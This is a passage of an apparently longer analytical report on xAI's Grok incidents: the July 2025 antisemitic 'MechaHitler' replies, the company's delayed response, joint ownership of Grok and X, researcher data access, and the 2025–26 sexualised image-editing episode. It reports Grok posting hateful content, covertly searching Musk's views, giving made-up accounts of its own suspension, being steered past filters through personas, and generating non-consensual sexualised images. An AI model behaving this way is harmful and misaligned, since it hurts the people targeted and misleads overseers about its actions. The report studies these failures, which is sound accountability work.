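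Another restored instruction, which told Grok that it must mention any news, backstory or world event related to the post, could have led it to bring the floods and the troll account into other conversations. xAI did not include this line among the three it blamed. Readers of a screenshot also can't be sure that a reply was unprompted. Posts addressed to Grok can contain invisible instructions, as thezvi noted, and Grok can search X for material that is not in the thread. The unprompted replies therefore cast doubt on xAI's choice of three lines, but not necessarily on the claim that the old instructions were to blame.

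A more serious difficulty is that Grok gave the answers about Hollywood at least a day before the update of 8 July, so the update cannot have caused them. The Verge reports that they also came before the change to the published prompt. The user had asked a leading question, but Grok went along with it even before the update. According to Axios, Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council also pointed out that Grok had used the catchphrase "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was not new. Some of those uses may have been innocent, since the phrase also has an ordinary meaning.

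Reichlin-Melnick nonetheless blamed the instructions that Musk's company had added a few days before. The "politically incorrect" line, as published, seems too mild to explain Grok's behavior. thezvi was very confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything similar. Another observer, quoted in the same post, pointed to a larger edit two days earlier, which had removed warnings about relying on posts on X and web search results. That edit would fit xAI's statement that Grok had become too susceptible to users' posts, but xAI did not mention it.

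The *New York Times* later put political questions to Grok under different versions of its prompt, The Decoder reports. By 11 July, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A few lines in a prompt can therefore noticeably change a model's politics, but a shift of that size is still far from praise for Hitler.

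Musk's explanations varied. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is close to xAI's account. But on 12 July, in a post reproduced by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". xAI's apology had just said the cause was independent of the underlying model. The apology and Musk's second post can be partly reconciled, because instructions only bring out what a model has learned to write. A model trained on less of this "garbage" might only have been rude when given the same instructions.

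Grok also generated explanations, replying to one user that Musk's "recent tweaks" had relaxed its filters and to the journalist Jane Coaston that the behaviour began with a "July 5 update", according to The Independent. These explanations are no use as evidence, because a language model has no access to the history of its own software and will produce a plausible answer anyway.

xAI could settle most of this by publishing its ablation results, along with the rate of hateful replies before and after 2 am on 8 July. It published only its conclusions. Gizmodo, which had covered the weekend's replies, judged Tuesday's to be much more extreme, so something probably did change in between, and the restored instructions are a plausible cause. But the sudden attention of thousands of users trying to provoke the chatbot could also account for part of the difference. Nothing in xAI's explanation covers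 the weekend.

### Sixteen hours or four days

The time between the fault and the effective action depends on which of these causes one accepts. In each case, the effective action was ending Grok's text replies at 6:13 pm on 8 July.

| Start of the fault | Eastern time | Time from fault |
|---|---|---|
| The update that xAI blamed | 8 July, about 2 am | About 16 hours 13 minutes |
| The change to the published prompt | 6 July, 7:01 pm | 47 hours 12 minutes |
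| The replies about Hollywood, using Axios' date | 5 July | 66 to 90 hours |

The first figure is the best one for the praise of Hitler and similar posts, but it is an upper limit because nobody has dated the first bad reply after the update. The third figure is better for antisemitic replies in general.

The earliest timestamped public remark is in a screenshot in Gizmodo's *‘Round Them Up’*, which shows a user egging Grok on at 12:25 pm on 8 July but gives no time zone. If someone in the mainland United States took the screenshot, the remark was posted between 12:25 and 3:25 pm Eastern, and xAI acted 2 hours 48 minutes to 5 hours 48 minutes later. Other users may have commented earlier. The Verge had described the Hollywood replies on 7 July, 18 to 42 hours before xAI acted, and Gizmodo had also reported on them.

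xAI's staff also knew for some hours. They noticed the replies "on the morning of July 8", and since morning in California ends at 3 pm Eastern, they took at least 3 hours and 13 minutes to silence the account. They may have taken much longer. xAI says that it began investigating immediately, and gives "increased abusive usage" as its reason for finally disabling the replies.

xAI did not need to diagnose the problem before silencing the account or restoring the previous day's software. It could have silenced the account within minutes and looked for the faulty lines afterwards, with little inconvenience to users, who still had the private chatbot. A rollback might have been harder if staff did not at first connect the replies with an update to a different part of the system.

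### The safeguards promised in May

xAI had been through something similar eight weeks earlier. In the early hours of 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt, and the chatbot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated questions. Users had asked about baseball, taxes and a video of a cat drinking water.

xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that had broken its policies, and put the earlier prompt back. Czopek dates the statement to 15 May and The Decoder (2025) to the 16th. The post's ID number gives 01:08 UTC on 16 May, which was 9:08 pm on the 15th in New York, so both are right. The company did not say who had made the change. It had blamed an employee in February as well, after users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

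The Intercept (2025) reports that in May xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop staff from changing the prompt without review, and set up a "24/7 monitoring team". All three promises are relevant to what happened in July.

Because xAI published its prompts on GitHub, reporters could read the "politically incorrect" line and write about it before the worst posts appeared. But Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not being afraid to offend people, which xAI later blamed, is missing from the history of the published prompts. xAI's software added the old instructions separately, so this does not contradict the company's account, but outsiders reading the published prompt could not have known what Grok was receiving. Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

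The promise of review had a similar gap, because a rule about editing the prompt may not cover a change to other software that adds text to it. In its apology, xAI described standard tests before any change to the X account, but it gave the most detail on tests for a new model, and this update didn't change the model. xAI did not say whether anyone tested the update, so it is unclear whether the tests were skipped or missed the problem.

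The monitoring is harder to judge. The update went live at 11 pm in California, and staff noticed the bad replies the next morning. If Grok produced anything alarming overnight, a team on duty around the clock missed it for hours. The delay after staff noticed is a separate failure, because monitoring doesn't help if nobody is ready to switch the account off. After the July episode, xAI announced additional monitoring and checks before release, much as it had promised in May.

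### Counts, views and deletions

The most specific count of harmful posts comes from a letter that 14 U.S. senators and two members of the House of Representatives sent to Musk, dated 21 July 2025. They wrote that Grok had repeated a trope commonly used by neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour. The letter does not identify the trope, the hour or the source of the count. If the trope was "every damn time", a simple search for the phrase would also have found replies in which Grok explained it or apologised for it.

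Still, 100 an hour is a lot even for Grok. Bobek and colleagues' collection from the spring averages about 227 Grok posts an hour. Their queries may have missed some posts, and Grok probably posted more on 8 July, so the share of its posts can't be calculated. But 100 an hour is too many for the trouble to have been limited to the few screenshots that became famous.

Groups that monitor antisemitism did not provide better numbers. The Anti-Defamation League based its condemnation on "brief initial testing". *When AI goes full Nazi*, by OHPI, an Australian group that tracks online hate, refers to "large amounts" of such content but gives no count. The AI Incident Database lists 34 reports on the episode, but these are mostly news articles and do not give the number of posts.

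A screenshot published by Gizmodo gives a rough idea of exposure. It shows a reply in which Grok listed Jewish academics as further examples of the supposed pattern. Between one and two hours after it was posted, the reply had apparently received 94,000 views, 2,300 likes and 286 reposts, while the post it answered had 24,600 views. That was more than 2,000 times as many views as the median Grok reply received in Bobek and colleagues' sample.

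With a half-life of 80 minutes, a post of that age would have had between 41% and 65% of its eventual views, so it would have reached roughly 145,000 to 230,000 if xAI had left it up. Posts that attract this much attention probably keep drawing views for longer, so the total might have been higher. Multiplying these figures by the number of harmful posts would not give a sound estimate of their combined views, because Gizmodo presumably chose a reply that people had noticed. Grok's follower count, which Wakerell-Cruz puts at nearly five million in *Elon Musk’s Grok praises Hitler, posts violent, sexual content*, is no better for estimating them.

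xAI has not published the number of posts it deleted. CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted* refers to "several". Blue Square Alliance, a campaign against antisemitism, refers to "many" and adds that they disappeared only after they had begun to circulate widely. Some stayed up longer. When WIRED published its report, one reply in which Grok joked about being compared to Hitler was still live.

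The company also seems to have started deleting posts before it silenced the account. Engadget reports that when a user showed Grok a screenshot of its post about Hitler, Grok replied that the line had been deleted. If that was true, staff were removing old posts while the chatbot was still writing new ones. CBS News found that Grok sometimes admitted its error and then carried on in the same conversation.

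Suppose that the worst posts appeared steadily over the six hours before 6:13 pm, and that xAI deleted them all at that time. The formula for a steady stream of posts implies that they would already have received about 69% of their eventual views if the half-life was 80 minutes, or 15% if it was 12 hours. The deletions actually took longer, and users had been sharing screenshots all afternoon. NPR reported that Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, was among those who cheered the posts on.

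Almost all other information about the spread is missing, including how many replies Grok posted during the 16 hours, how many were hateful, and how many views the deleted ones had received. Unlike Tay's tweets, Grok's posts showed public view counts, but those counts disappeared when the posts were deleted. X, which xAI owned by then, should have data on all of this.

### After the reversal

xAI deleted the old instructions, rewrote the software around them, and tested the system again by simulating the threads that had gone wrong. No comparable stream of posts appeared in the following days. But the company was changing the chatbot in other ways at the same time. Grok 4 came out about 29 hours after the text replies stopped, on a date that Musk had set before the trouble began.

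An expert quoted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* had warned that a real fix would probably require retraining, and that filters and prompt changes before the launch of Grok 4 would be "Band-Aids". Soon after the launch, when users asked Grok 4 which group, in one word, was mainly responsible for mass migration to the West, it answered "Jews", according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

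The "politically incorrect" line also came back. xAI had removed it from Grok 3's prompt, but MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it in Grok 4's prompt in mid-July. If xAI was right that the line had nothing to do with the antisemitic posts, keeping it was consistent, but it is less clear why the company removed it on 8 July, except as a precaution.

Copies of the July posts remained on web pages that Grok searched after the originals were deleted, and they caused a new fault. On 15 July, xAI acknowledged that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and gave that name as its answer. In the same statement, which Willison reproduces, xAI admitted that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion. xAI corrected both faults by changing the prompt.

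### Courts, regulators and lawmakers

Musk Watch reported that a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content because of comments about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and religious values. Some reports described this as a ban on the chatbot. On 9 July, Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over remarks about its prime minister. Both countries were reacting to insults against politicians, so the complaints that week were not only about antisemitism. xAI had already stopped the text replies by then, so neither country's action could have shortened the episode.

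Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned the same day without mentioning Grok. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that xAI lost a planned partnership with the US government after the episode.

In their letter, the lawmakers asked Musk how xAI tests updates for antisemitism, what checks it had introduced after May, and whether there had been warning signs before the release. They set a deadline of 11 August. If xAI answered, neither side appears to have published the reply.

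The letter's questions could also have been more precise. They cover updates on 14 May and 4 July, but not the one on the night of 7 July, which xAI had publicly blamed nine days before the letter. xAI could therefore have answered every question about 4 July accurately without explaining who approved the 7 July update or whether anyone had tested it. According to the letter, xAI also attributed a reply doubting the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust to May's unauthorised change, but The Decoder reported at the time that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected.

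## What changes when the developer owns the posting platform

The lawmakers could put all their questions about Grok in one letter to Musk because he controlled both xAI, which ran the chatbot, and X, which published its replies. In 2016 a similar letter about Tay would have had to go to both Microsoft and Twitter. The table shows who held each of the controls that matter when a chatbot posts in public.

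| Control | Tay, 2016 | Grok, since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off or changing the model | Microsoft | xAI |
| Stopping posts from the account | Microsoft | xAI |
| Deleting individual posts | Microsoft and Twitter | xAI and X |
| Suspending the account | Twitter | X |
| Deciding how widely posts appear in feeds | Twitter | X |
| Giving outsiders data about the posts | Twitter | X |

Because Microsoft and Twitter were separate companies, either could have silenced Tay. Microsoft could stop its software from posting, and Twitter could have suspended the account without Microsoft's consent, for example if nobody at Microsoft had been at work that evening. There is no sign that Twitter tried, either on the first night or a week later, when Tay flooded its followers' timelines.

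For Grok, the two names in the last column refer to the same owner. Fortune reports that xAI bought X in March 2025, in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. Musk wrote that the companies would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent". His rocket company, SpaceX, later bought both. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, dates the first merger to 28 March 2025 and the second to 2 February 2026. SpaceX went public in June, and xAI and X now share the brand SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

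Neither merger changed who was in charge. The filing describes both as deals between businesses under common control. Grok's account had already been answering posts on X since 7 March 2025, three weeks before the first merger. The stock market listing didn't add an independent check either, because Musk's shares carry enough votes to elect most of the board and decide any shareholder vote.

### What a single owner can do

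A developer that owns the platform has options that Microsoft lacked. Suppose Grok starts to insult people occasionally, and staff are not yet sure how serious the problem is. They could let it keep answering the people who ask it questions but keep its replies out of other people's feeds. X's ranking code already lowers the scores of replies, and a much lower score for Grok's account would hide most of its replies from strangers.

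The owner could also search X for screenshots of a deleted reply, or show a correction to the accounts that had viewed the original. Microsoft would have needed Twitter's help for any of this. xAI has not said it used such measures in July 2025, when it deleted posts and stopped Grok's text replies.

X can also limit who can make Grok post. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that at busy times only paying subscribers now get replies from Grok. The restriction is meant to cope with demand, but it would also reduce the number of people who could provoke a faulty chatbot.

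### What a single owner stands to gain

The same owner has commercial reasons to keep the chatbot posting. According to SpaceX, about 117 million people a month were using Grok's features at the end of March 2026, up from 89 million three months earlier. They made up about a fifth of the combined monthly users of Grok and X. The AI business, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. The company plans to raise X's revenue partly by "increasing engagement across our users", as quoted by Social Media Today, and an outrageous reply from Grok can produce a lot of engagement.

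Misbehaviour also harms the owner. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned investors about "heightened risks, including reputational harm" from Grok's "Spicy Mode", a setting with looser limits on content. Offensive posts may also drive away advertisers. So the owner has reasons both to act and to wait, and can weigh them in private. If Twitter had suspended Tay against Microsoft's wishes, the disagreement would probably have become public.

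The same owner also controls the chatbot's instructions and the rules for judging its posts. In February 2025, for example, Grok's instructions included one to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee for the change. Even if that employee acted alone, the change shielded Musk from criticism in his own chatbot's answers.

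In Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), Mike Masnick makes the broader accusation that Musk has built a network to promote his own politics through its feeds, moderation and chatbot. His evidence includes a July 2025 post in which Musk complained that it was hard to make Grok less "woke" without turning it into "mechahitler". The post is good evidence that Musk takes a personal interest in Grok's politics. It is weaker evidence of how he would respond to a fault, since he presented MechaHitler as a failure and xAI silenced the account.

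A platform may not be neutral even when another company owns the chatbot. Perplexity, a rival AI company, also runs a bot that answers questions on X. If that bot started praising Hitler, either company could stop it, but X would be judging a competitor and might suspend it too quickly. With Grok, X might be too slow to act. If Musk's company decides to leave the chatbot running, the pressure to stop it has to come from outside, for example from Ofcom, the British regulator that later investigated X over Grok's images.

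### Fifteen minutes in August

X once suspended Grok, on Monday 11 August 2025, less than five weeks after the MechaHitler posts. Visitors to Grok's page saw the standard notice that X suspends accounts that break its rules. The suspension lasted roughly 15 minutes, according to Herbert (2025), citing *Rolling Stone*. The account came back without its blue check mark, which soon reappeared, and posted that it was "more based than ever" ("based" is slang for unapologetically opinionated).

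X and xAI gave no official explanation. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) reports that X's press team did not immediately respond to questions, and that Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error". RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reports that he also joked about the company shooting itself in the foot. According to NDTV, he mentioned misunderstandings inside X and xAI.

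Grok gave at least three contradictory explanations for its suspension, according to Gizmodo. In one, xAI had removed some inappropriate posts and added safeguards against hate speech. In another, X had suspended the account because Grok had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Headlines repeated the Gaza version, although Grok had access to neither X's moderation records nor its own software history. Musk also wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

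Nobody outside the company knows who or what decided to suspend Grok. An automatic system may have reacted to user complaints, or an employee may have made a mistake. Musk's phrase "dumb error" would fit either explanation. If X's moderators or software acted without consulting xAI, there was some internal check on Grok. But the suspension lasted only 15 minutes, and X never said which rule Grok had supposedly broken.

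The suspension also shows that X had a quick way to silence the whole account, but it did not suspend Grok on 8 July, when the chatbot was praising Hitler. xAI stopped the text replies itself, at least 3 hours and 13 minutes after staff had noticed the problem. The company therefore reversed the mistaken suspension at least 12 times as fast as it stopped Grok's worst posts. The comparison is a little unfair, because a suspended account is easy to notice and restore, while staff in July had to decide how serious the replies were.

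### The loop between Grok and X

Grok uses posts on X to write its replies, which are then posted on X. Each reply joins the thread that prompted it, so the next time someone tags Grok there, its earlier reply may be part of its input. Later searches can also find the reply.

SpaceX's filing calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI and claims that current posts from many viewpoints make Grok more truthful. Such posts may help with breaking news, but they also include rumours, jokes and Grok's earlier mistakes. Posts about Grok calling itself MechaHitler later led it to give that name as its surname.

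The chatbot can also draw on the owner's posts. On 11 July 2025, Willison asked the new Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer (Willison, *Grok*, 2025). The app displayed the model's reasoning as the model searched the web for Musk's position, then searched X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and the model then answered "Israel".

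Others got similar results. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations in an answer to the data scientist Jeremy Howard concerned Musk's views, and that TechCrunch saw the same behaviour on several other controversial subjects. In one user's test, however, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

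Masnick thought Grok's searches for Musk's views were deliberate deception, partly because a security researcher had seen Grok try to hide them. Willison thought they were probably unintended. He got Grok to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to look for sources representing all sides, but nothing about Musk. He guessed that the model had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, so it looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than "you", Grok produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

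xAI gave much the same explanation four days later. It added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The evidence favours Willison's view, although xAI did not explain why Grok would hide a search. But if he is right, an owner's opinions can shape a chatbot's answers without anyone giving an order, which makes the influence harder to notice. Willison tested the private app and not the account on X, so it is unclear how often the public replies drew on Musk's posts.

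A bot can get into such a loop on a platform that its developer doesn't own, as Perplexity's could on X. But a company that owns both the bot and the platform can change every stage, from the posts that a search returns to the feeds where the answer appears. For example, the company could break part of the loop by leaving Grok's own posts out of the search results. That would be more reliable than telling the model to ignore them, which works only if the model follows the instruction.

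### How people use Grok on X

Bobek and colleagues collected 452,045 of Grok's replies in the spring of 2025. Their study gives the most detailed account of Grok's role in ordinary conversation. The complete exchanges in their sample concerned 69,157 different posts.

About 80% of the requests to Grok came as replies in existing threads. The largest group (37%) asked for information, 18% asked Grok to verify something, and 13% tried to draw it into a debate. Politics was the most common topic, and just over half of the requests were in languages other than English. Most users (77%) asked only once. The study covers only Grok's first three months on the platform, so that may have changed since.

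Other research suggests total traffic was far larger than this collection. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025, which they put at 7.6% of all interactions with the two. That implies about 22 million interactions, or some 3,800 an hour. Even if Perplexity's bot received half of the traffic, Bobek and colleagues collected only a fraction of Grok's output. The lawmakers' July figure of 100 appearances of a hateful phrase in an hour may therefore represent only a few per cent of Grok's replies.

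The evidence on Grok's accuracy is mixed. In June 2025, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined Grok's answers about a conflict that had filled X with recycled footage and AI-generated scenes of strikes. Chopra (2025), in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*, says the study found these answers inaccurate and contradictory. The first days of a war are probably the hardest case, because a chatbot can find few reliable reports.

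On a wider range of posts, Grok did better. Renault and colleagues first reported that it agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64%. A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and found nearly equal rates, 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. Grok may therefore be about as good as a professional at this task, but the test is weak evidence because the professionals disagreed with one another so often.

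In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by chatbots improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their political party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

Grok often gives readers little they can use to check its verdicts. Wack and Warren studied a 10% random sample of replies that asked Grok questions such as "is this true", which came to 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts to be true when it gave a clear verdict. Only 30% of its answers named a source or included a link, and another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

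Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected more than a million tweets involving Grok and found that people often ask it to settle political arguments, though its posts get far fewer likes and replies than posts by people. They also found that users could bypass its safety filters just by giving it a persona or getting it to mirror their tone. xAI had blamed the July posts on an update that told Grok to match the tone of a thread, so the weakness may go beyond that update.

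Community notes are slower than Grok and seldom appear on replies. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the first note that raters found helpful appeared a median of 21 hours after the original post, whereas Grok answered within three minutes of a request. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only one of 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check. Since most of Grok's own posts are replies, users are unlikely to see a note under an incorrect Grok post.

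Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who compared Community Notes activity with projections based on earlier trends. They found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projected levels in the three months after Grok's launch. Other changes at X could have contributed. If Grok is the cause, users are moving from a system that requires agreement among people with different views to one whose instructions the owner can quickly rewrite.

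### Why outsiders struggle to audit the spread

These studies were possible because Grok answers in public, but they can't cover posts deleted before the researchers collected their data. Records disappear quickly even without a scandal. By August 2026, 11.5% of the posts that users had asked Grok about in Wack and Warren's sample were no longer available.

When Microsoft deleted Tay's tweets, a separate company, Twitter, ran the servers, although it never released an independent count of the tweets. Grok and X have the same owner, which can delete Grok's posts, holds the fullest record of them, and decides which outsiders may see that record.

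The EU's Digital Services Act limits a platform owner's control over data by requiring very large platforms to let qualified researchers use public data to study risks to society. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the act, for misleading check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of the fine to the obstacles to researchers. X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, set tight quotas, and banned researchers from scraping (automatically collecting posts from the website). According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, platforms also may not use prices to restrict research. X had been charging commercial customers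 $5,000 a month for comparable data.

X is changing its practices while it fights the fine. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the company has promised free access, faster decisions on applications, and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public posts. The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026 and gave X until mid-January 2027 to carry it out before an outside audit. A board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient, mainly because of its provisions for that audit.

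The legal challenge is at the EU's General Court. Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports that X appealed in February 2026, arguing that the Commission had violated its right to due process. The US government asked in September to join the case on X's side. Among other objections, the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) criticizes the Commission for referring to a "single economic unit" under Musk's control when it set the fine. The department argues that regulators should not normally look behind a company's legal structure to reach its shareholders or their other businesses. In ETV Bharat's *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X* (2026), a Commission spokesperson replies that the Commission has plenty of evidence and is ready to defend the decision in court.

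Even if X keeps all its promises, researchers may not get the posts that matter most after a fault. X has promised "appropriate volumes of data", but Bekavac and Palmieri point out nobody has defined the phrase. They compared what TikTok showed to test accounts with what it supplied to researchers, and found that between 17.7% and 23.3% of the posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. Some had already been viewed millions of times. If X's system works the same way, even a researcher with full official access could not study the replies Grok posted on 8 July 2025 that xAI deleted.

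X could solve this by keeping deleted chatbot posts, with their view counts, in an archive for approved researchers, but there is no mention of this in the Commission's summary of the plan. Outsiders can also collect posts as they appear. Indicator already runs a public tracker of the tweets that users most often ask Grok to judge, with Grok's typical answer to each. A similar tracker that sampled Grok's replies every few minutes would preserve some of the evidence before anyone could delete it, if X did not block the collection.

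## Getting a correction from outside: Grok's image editing on X, 2025–26

Researchers and journalists did collect Grok's posts as they appeared during its next major fault. From late December 2025, X users had the chatbot turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images, which it posted publicly. The trouble came from a feature that xAI had just launched and could switch off, so this time the company did not have to search for a faulty update. xAI still took 16 days to block such edits on Grok's public account, and by then governments and regulators in several countries had intervened.

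### From the first complaints to the block

The feature let people edit any picture posted on X with one click. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a study by the British nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate, dates the surge in the feature's use to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced it. Two days later, Musk shared a joke picture of himself that Grok had made. Interest then rose sharply, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for the *New York Times*.

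Complaints began at about the same time as the surge. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) describes nearly a week of backlash before 3 January. The time from fault and the time from notice are therefore almost equal, and the table counts both from 29 December.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since 29 December |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | The company admits lapses in its safeguards | 4 |
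| 3 January | X warns users who request illegal images | 5 |
| 8 or 9 January | X limits Grok's image tools to paying users | 10 or 11 |
| 14 January | X stops Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing | 16 |
| By 14 October | Grok's separate app and website block pornographic content for people in Britain | Up to 289 |

Pulso's *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026) reports the admission of 2 January and the accompanying promise of immediate fixes. Ars Technica treats a post by X's safety team the next day as the first official response. The post blamed users for the illegal images, threatened them with suspension and legal consequences, and announced no change to Grok.

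Around this time X also removed the media tab, which gathers an account's pictures, from Grok's profile. Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* lists this before the British regulator's first approach to the company. Removing the tab made the images harder to browse but did not stop Grok from making more.

The limit to paying users was the first step that reduced the number of images, which fell sharply, though paying users could still create them. Conger and colleagues date the limit to 8 January and the Center for Countering Digital Hate to 9 January, possibly because of the time difference between the United States and Britain. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned unlawful images into "a premium service" and said the change proved X could act quickly when it wanted to, according to The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* (2026). Global News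 found on 11 January that free accounts could still create sexualised images.

The 14 January block applied to paying users too. City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X's Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* reports that X also restricted some functions in places where the images were illegal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate such images the next morning.

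Sixteen days is about 24 times as long as the 16 hours xAI took to silence Grok in July 2025. In July, the company stopped Grok's text replies while the account kept posting images. In January, it could have stopped the images and still let Grok answer questions.

The company had a commercial reason to wait. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of heavy traffic had brought the company its highest engagement ever. Bier did not mention the images, and nobody has shown that engagement caused the delay.

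### How many images Grok posted

Conger and colleagues obtained their totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. To estimate how many were sexualised, the reporters ran 525,000 of them through two AI models. One identified images containing women, the other classified those as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection by hand. The reporters' deliberately cautious estimate was that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

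The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted images of men and children, and its count started two days earlier. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, and an AI tool classified 12,995 of them as sexualised. That share implies about 3 million sexualised images in total, an average of 190 a minute over 11 days. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

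With a sample of this size, chance hardly affects the estimate of 3 million. It affects the second figure more, since a count of 101 is compatible with a total of about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" matters most, and the center's was broad enough to include swimwear. Its researchers did not see the users' requests or the original photographs, so they could not tell how many images were made without the consent of the person shown.

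Some later accounts go beyond this evidence. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The center's figure is an estimate of sexualised images under its own definition, not a count of illegal images. The Internet Watch Foundation, which identifies illegal images of children for the British authorities, found clearly criminal images on the dark web that appeared to come from Grok. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the foundation had found no such images from the chatbot on X by 8 January.

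Hourly figures vary because they measure different things. The center's total works out at about 11,400 sexualised images an hour. The *Guardian*, cited by The Week, counted only requests for one kind of edit and found up to 6,000 an hour at the end of the first week of January. The Mexican newspaper El Universal found 30 to 60 users a minute making similar requests, or 1,800 to 3,600 an hour. The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that Grok was posting 84 times as many sexual deepfakes an hour as the five largest deepfake websites combined, according to The Tyee (2026). By any of these figures, the images came far too fast for moderators to review one at a time.

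X's safety team was plainly aware of the problem on 3 January, but X took five more days to limit the feature to paying users. At the average rates in the two studies, Grok posted between 1 million and 1.4 million sexualised images in that time.

Exposure is unknown, as in the earlier cases. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample received 44 views. If each of the 1.8 million images had received only that many, the total would be about 79 million. The true total is probably higher, since the median doesn't reflect the large view counts of viral posts. Exposure is also a less complete measure of harm here than it was for Tay's insults, because a picture that only 44 people see can do serious damage if one of them is the victim's employer or classmate.

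Deleting the images took longer than stopping new ones. Nearly 30% of the images of children in the center's sample were still publicly available a week or more later, according to ENTER.CO's *Dos estados de EE. UU. demandan a SpaceX por las imágenes íntimas*. If the sample was typical, almost 7,000 such images were still available across X. Since a post reaches half its audience within 80 minutes, even the images that X deleted after a day would already have reached nearly all of theirs.

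### What Grok still produced

The January block covered Grok's public account. Grok's own app and website, where only the user sees each picture at first, still generated sexual content when Conger and colleagues published their analysis on 22 January.

After X announced the new limits, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with a series of requests, some of which explicitly warned that the person in the photograph did not consent (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, while systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

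The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests, chance could explain the difference. The reporters also chose requests that would test the limits, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. The tests do show that a user who said the subject had not consented could still get a picture most of the time. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes that Grok's public account, by contrast, was no longer producing the same flood of images.

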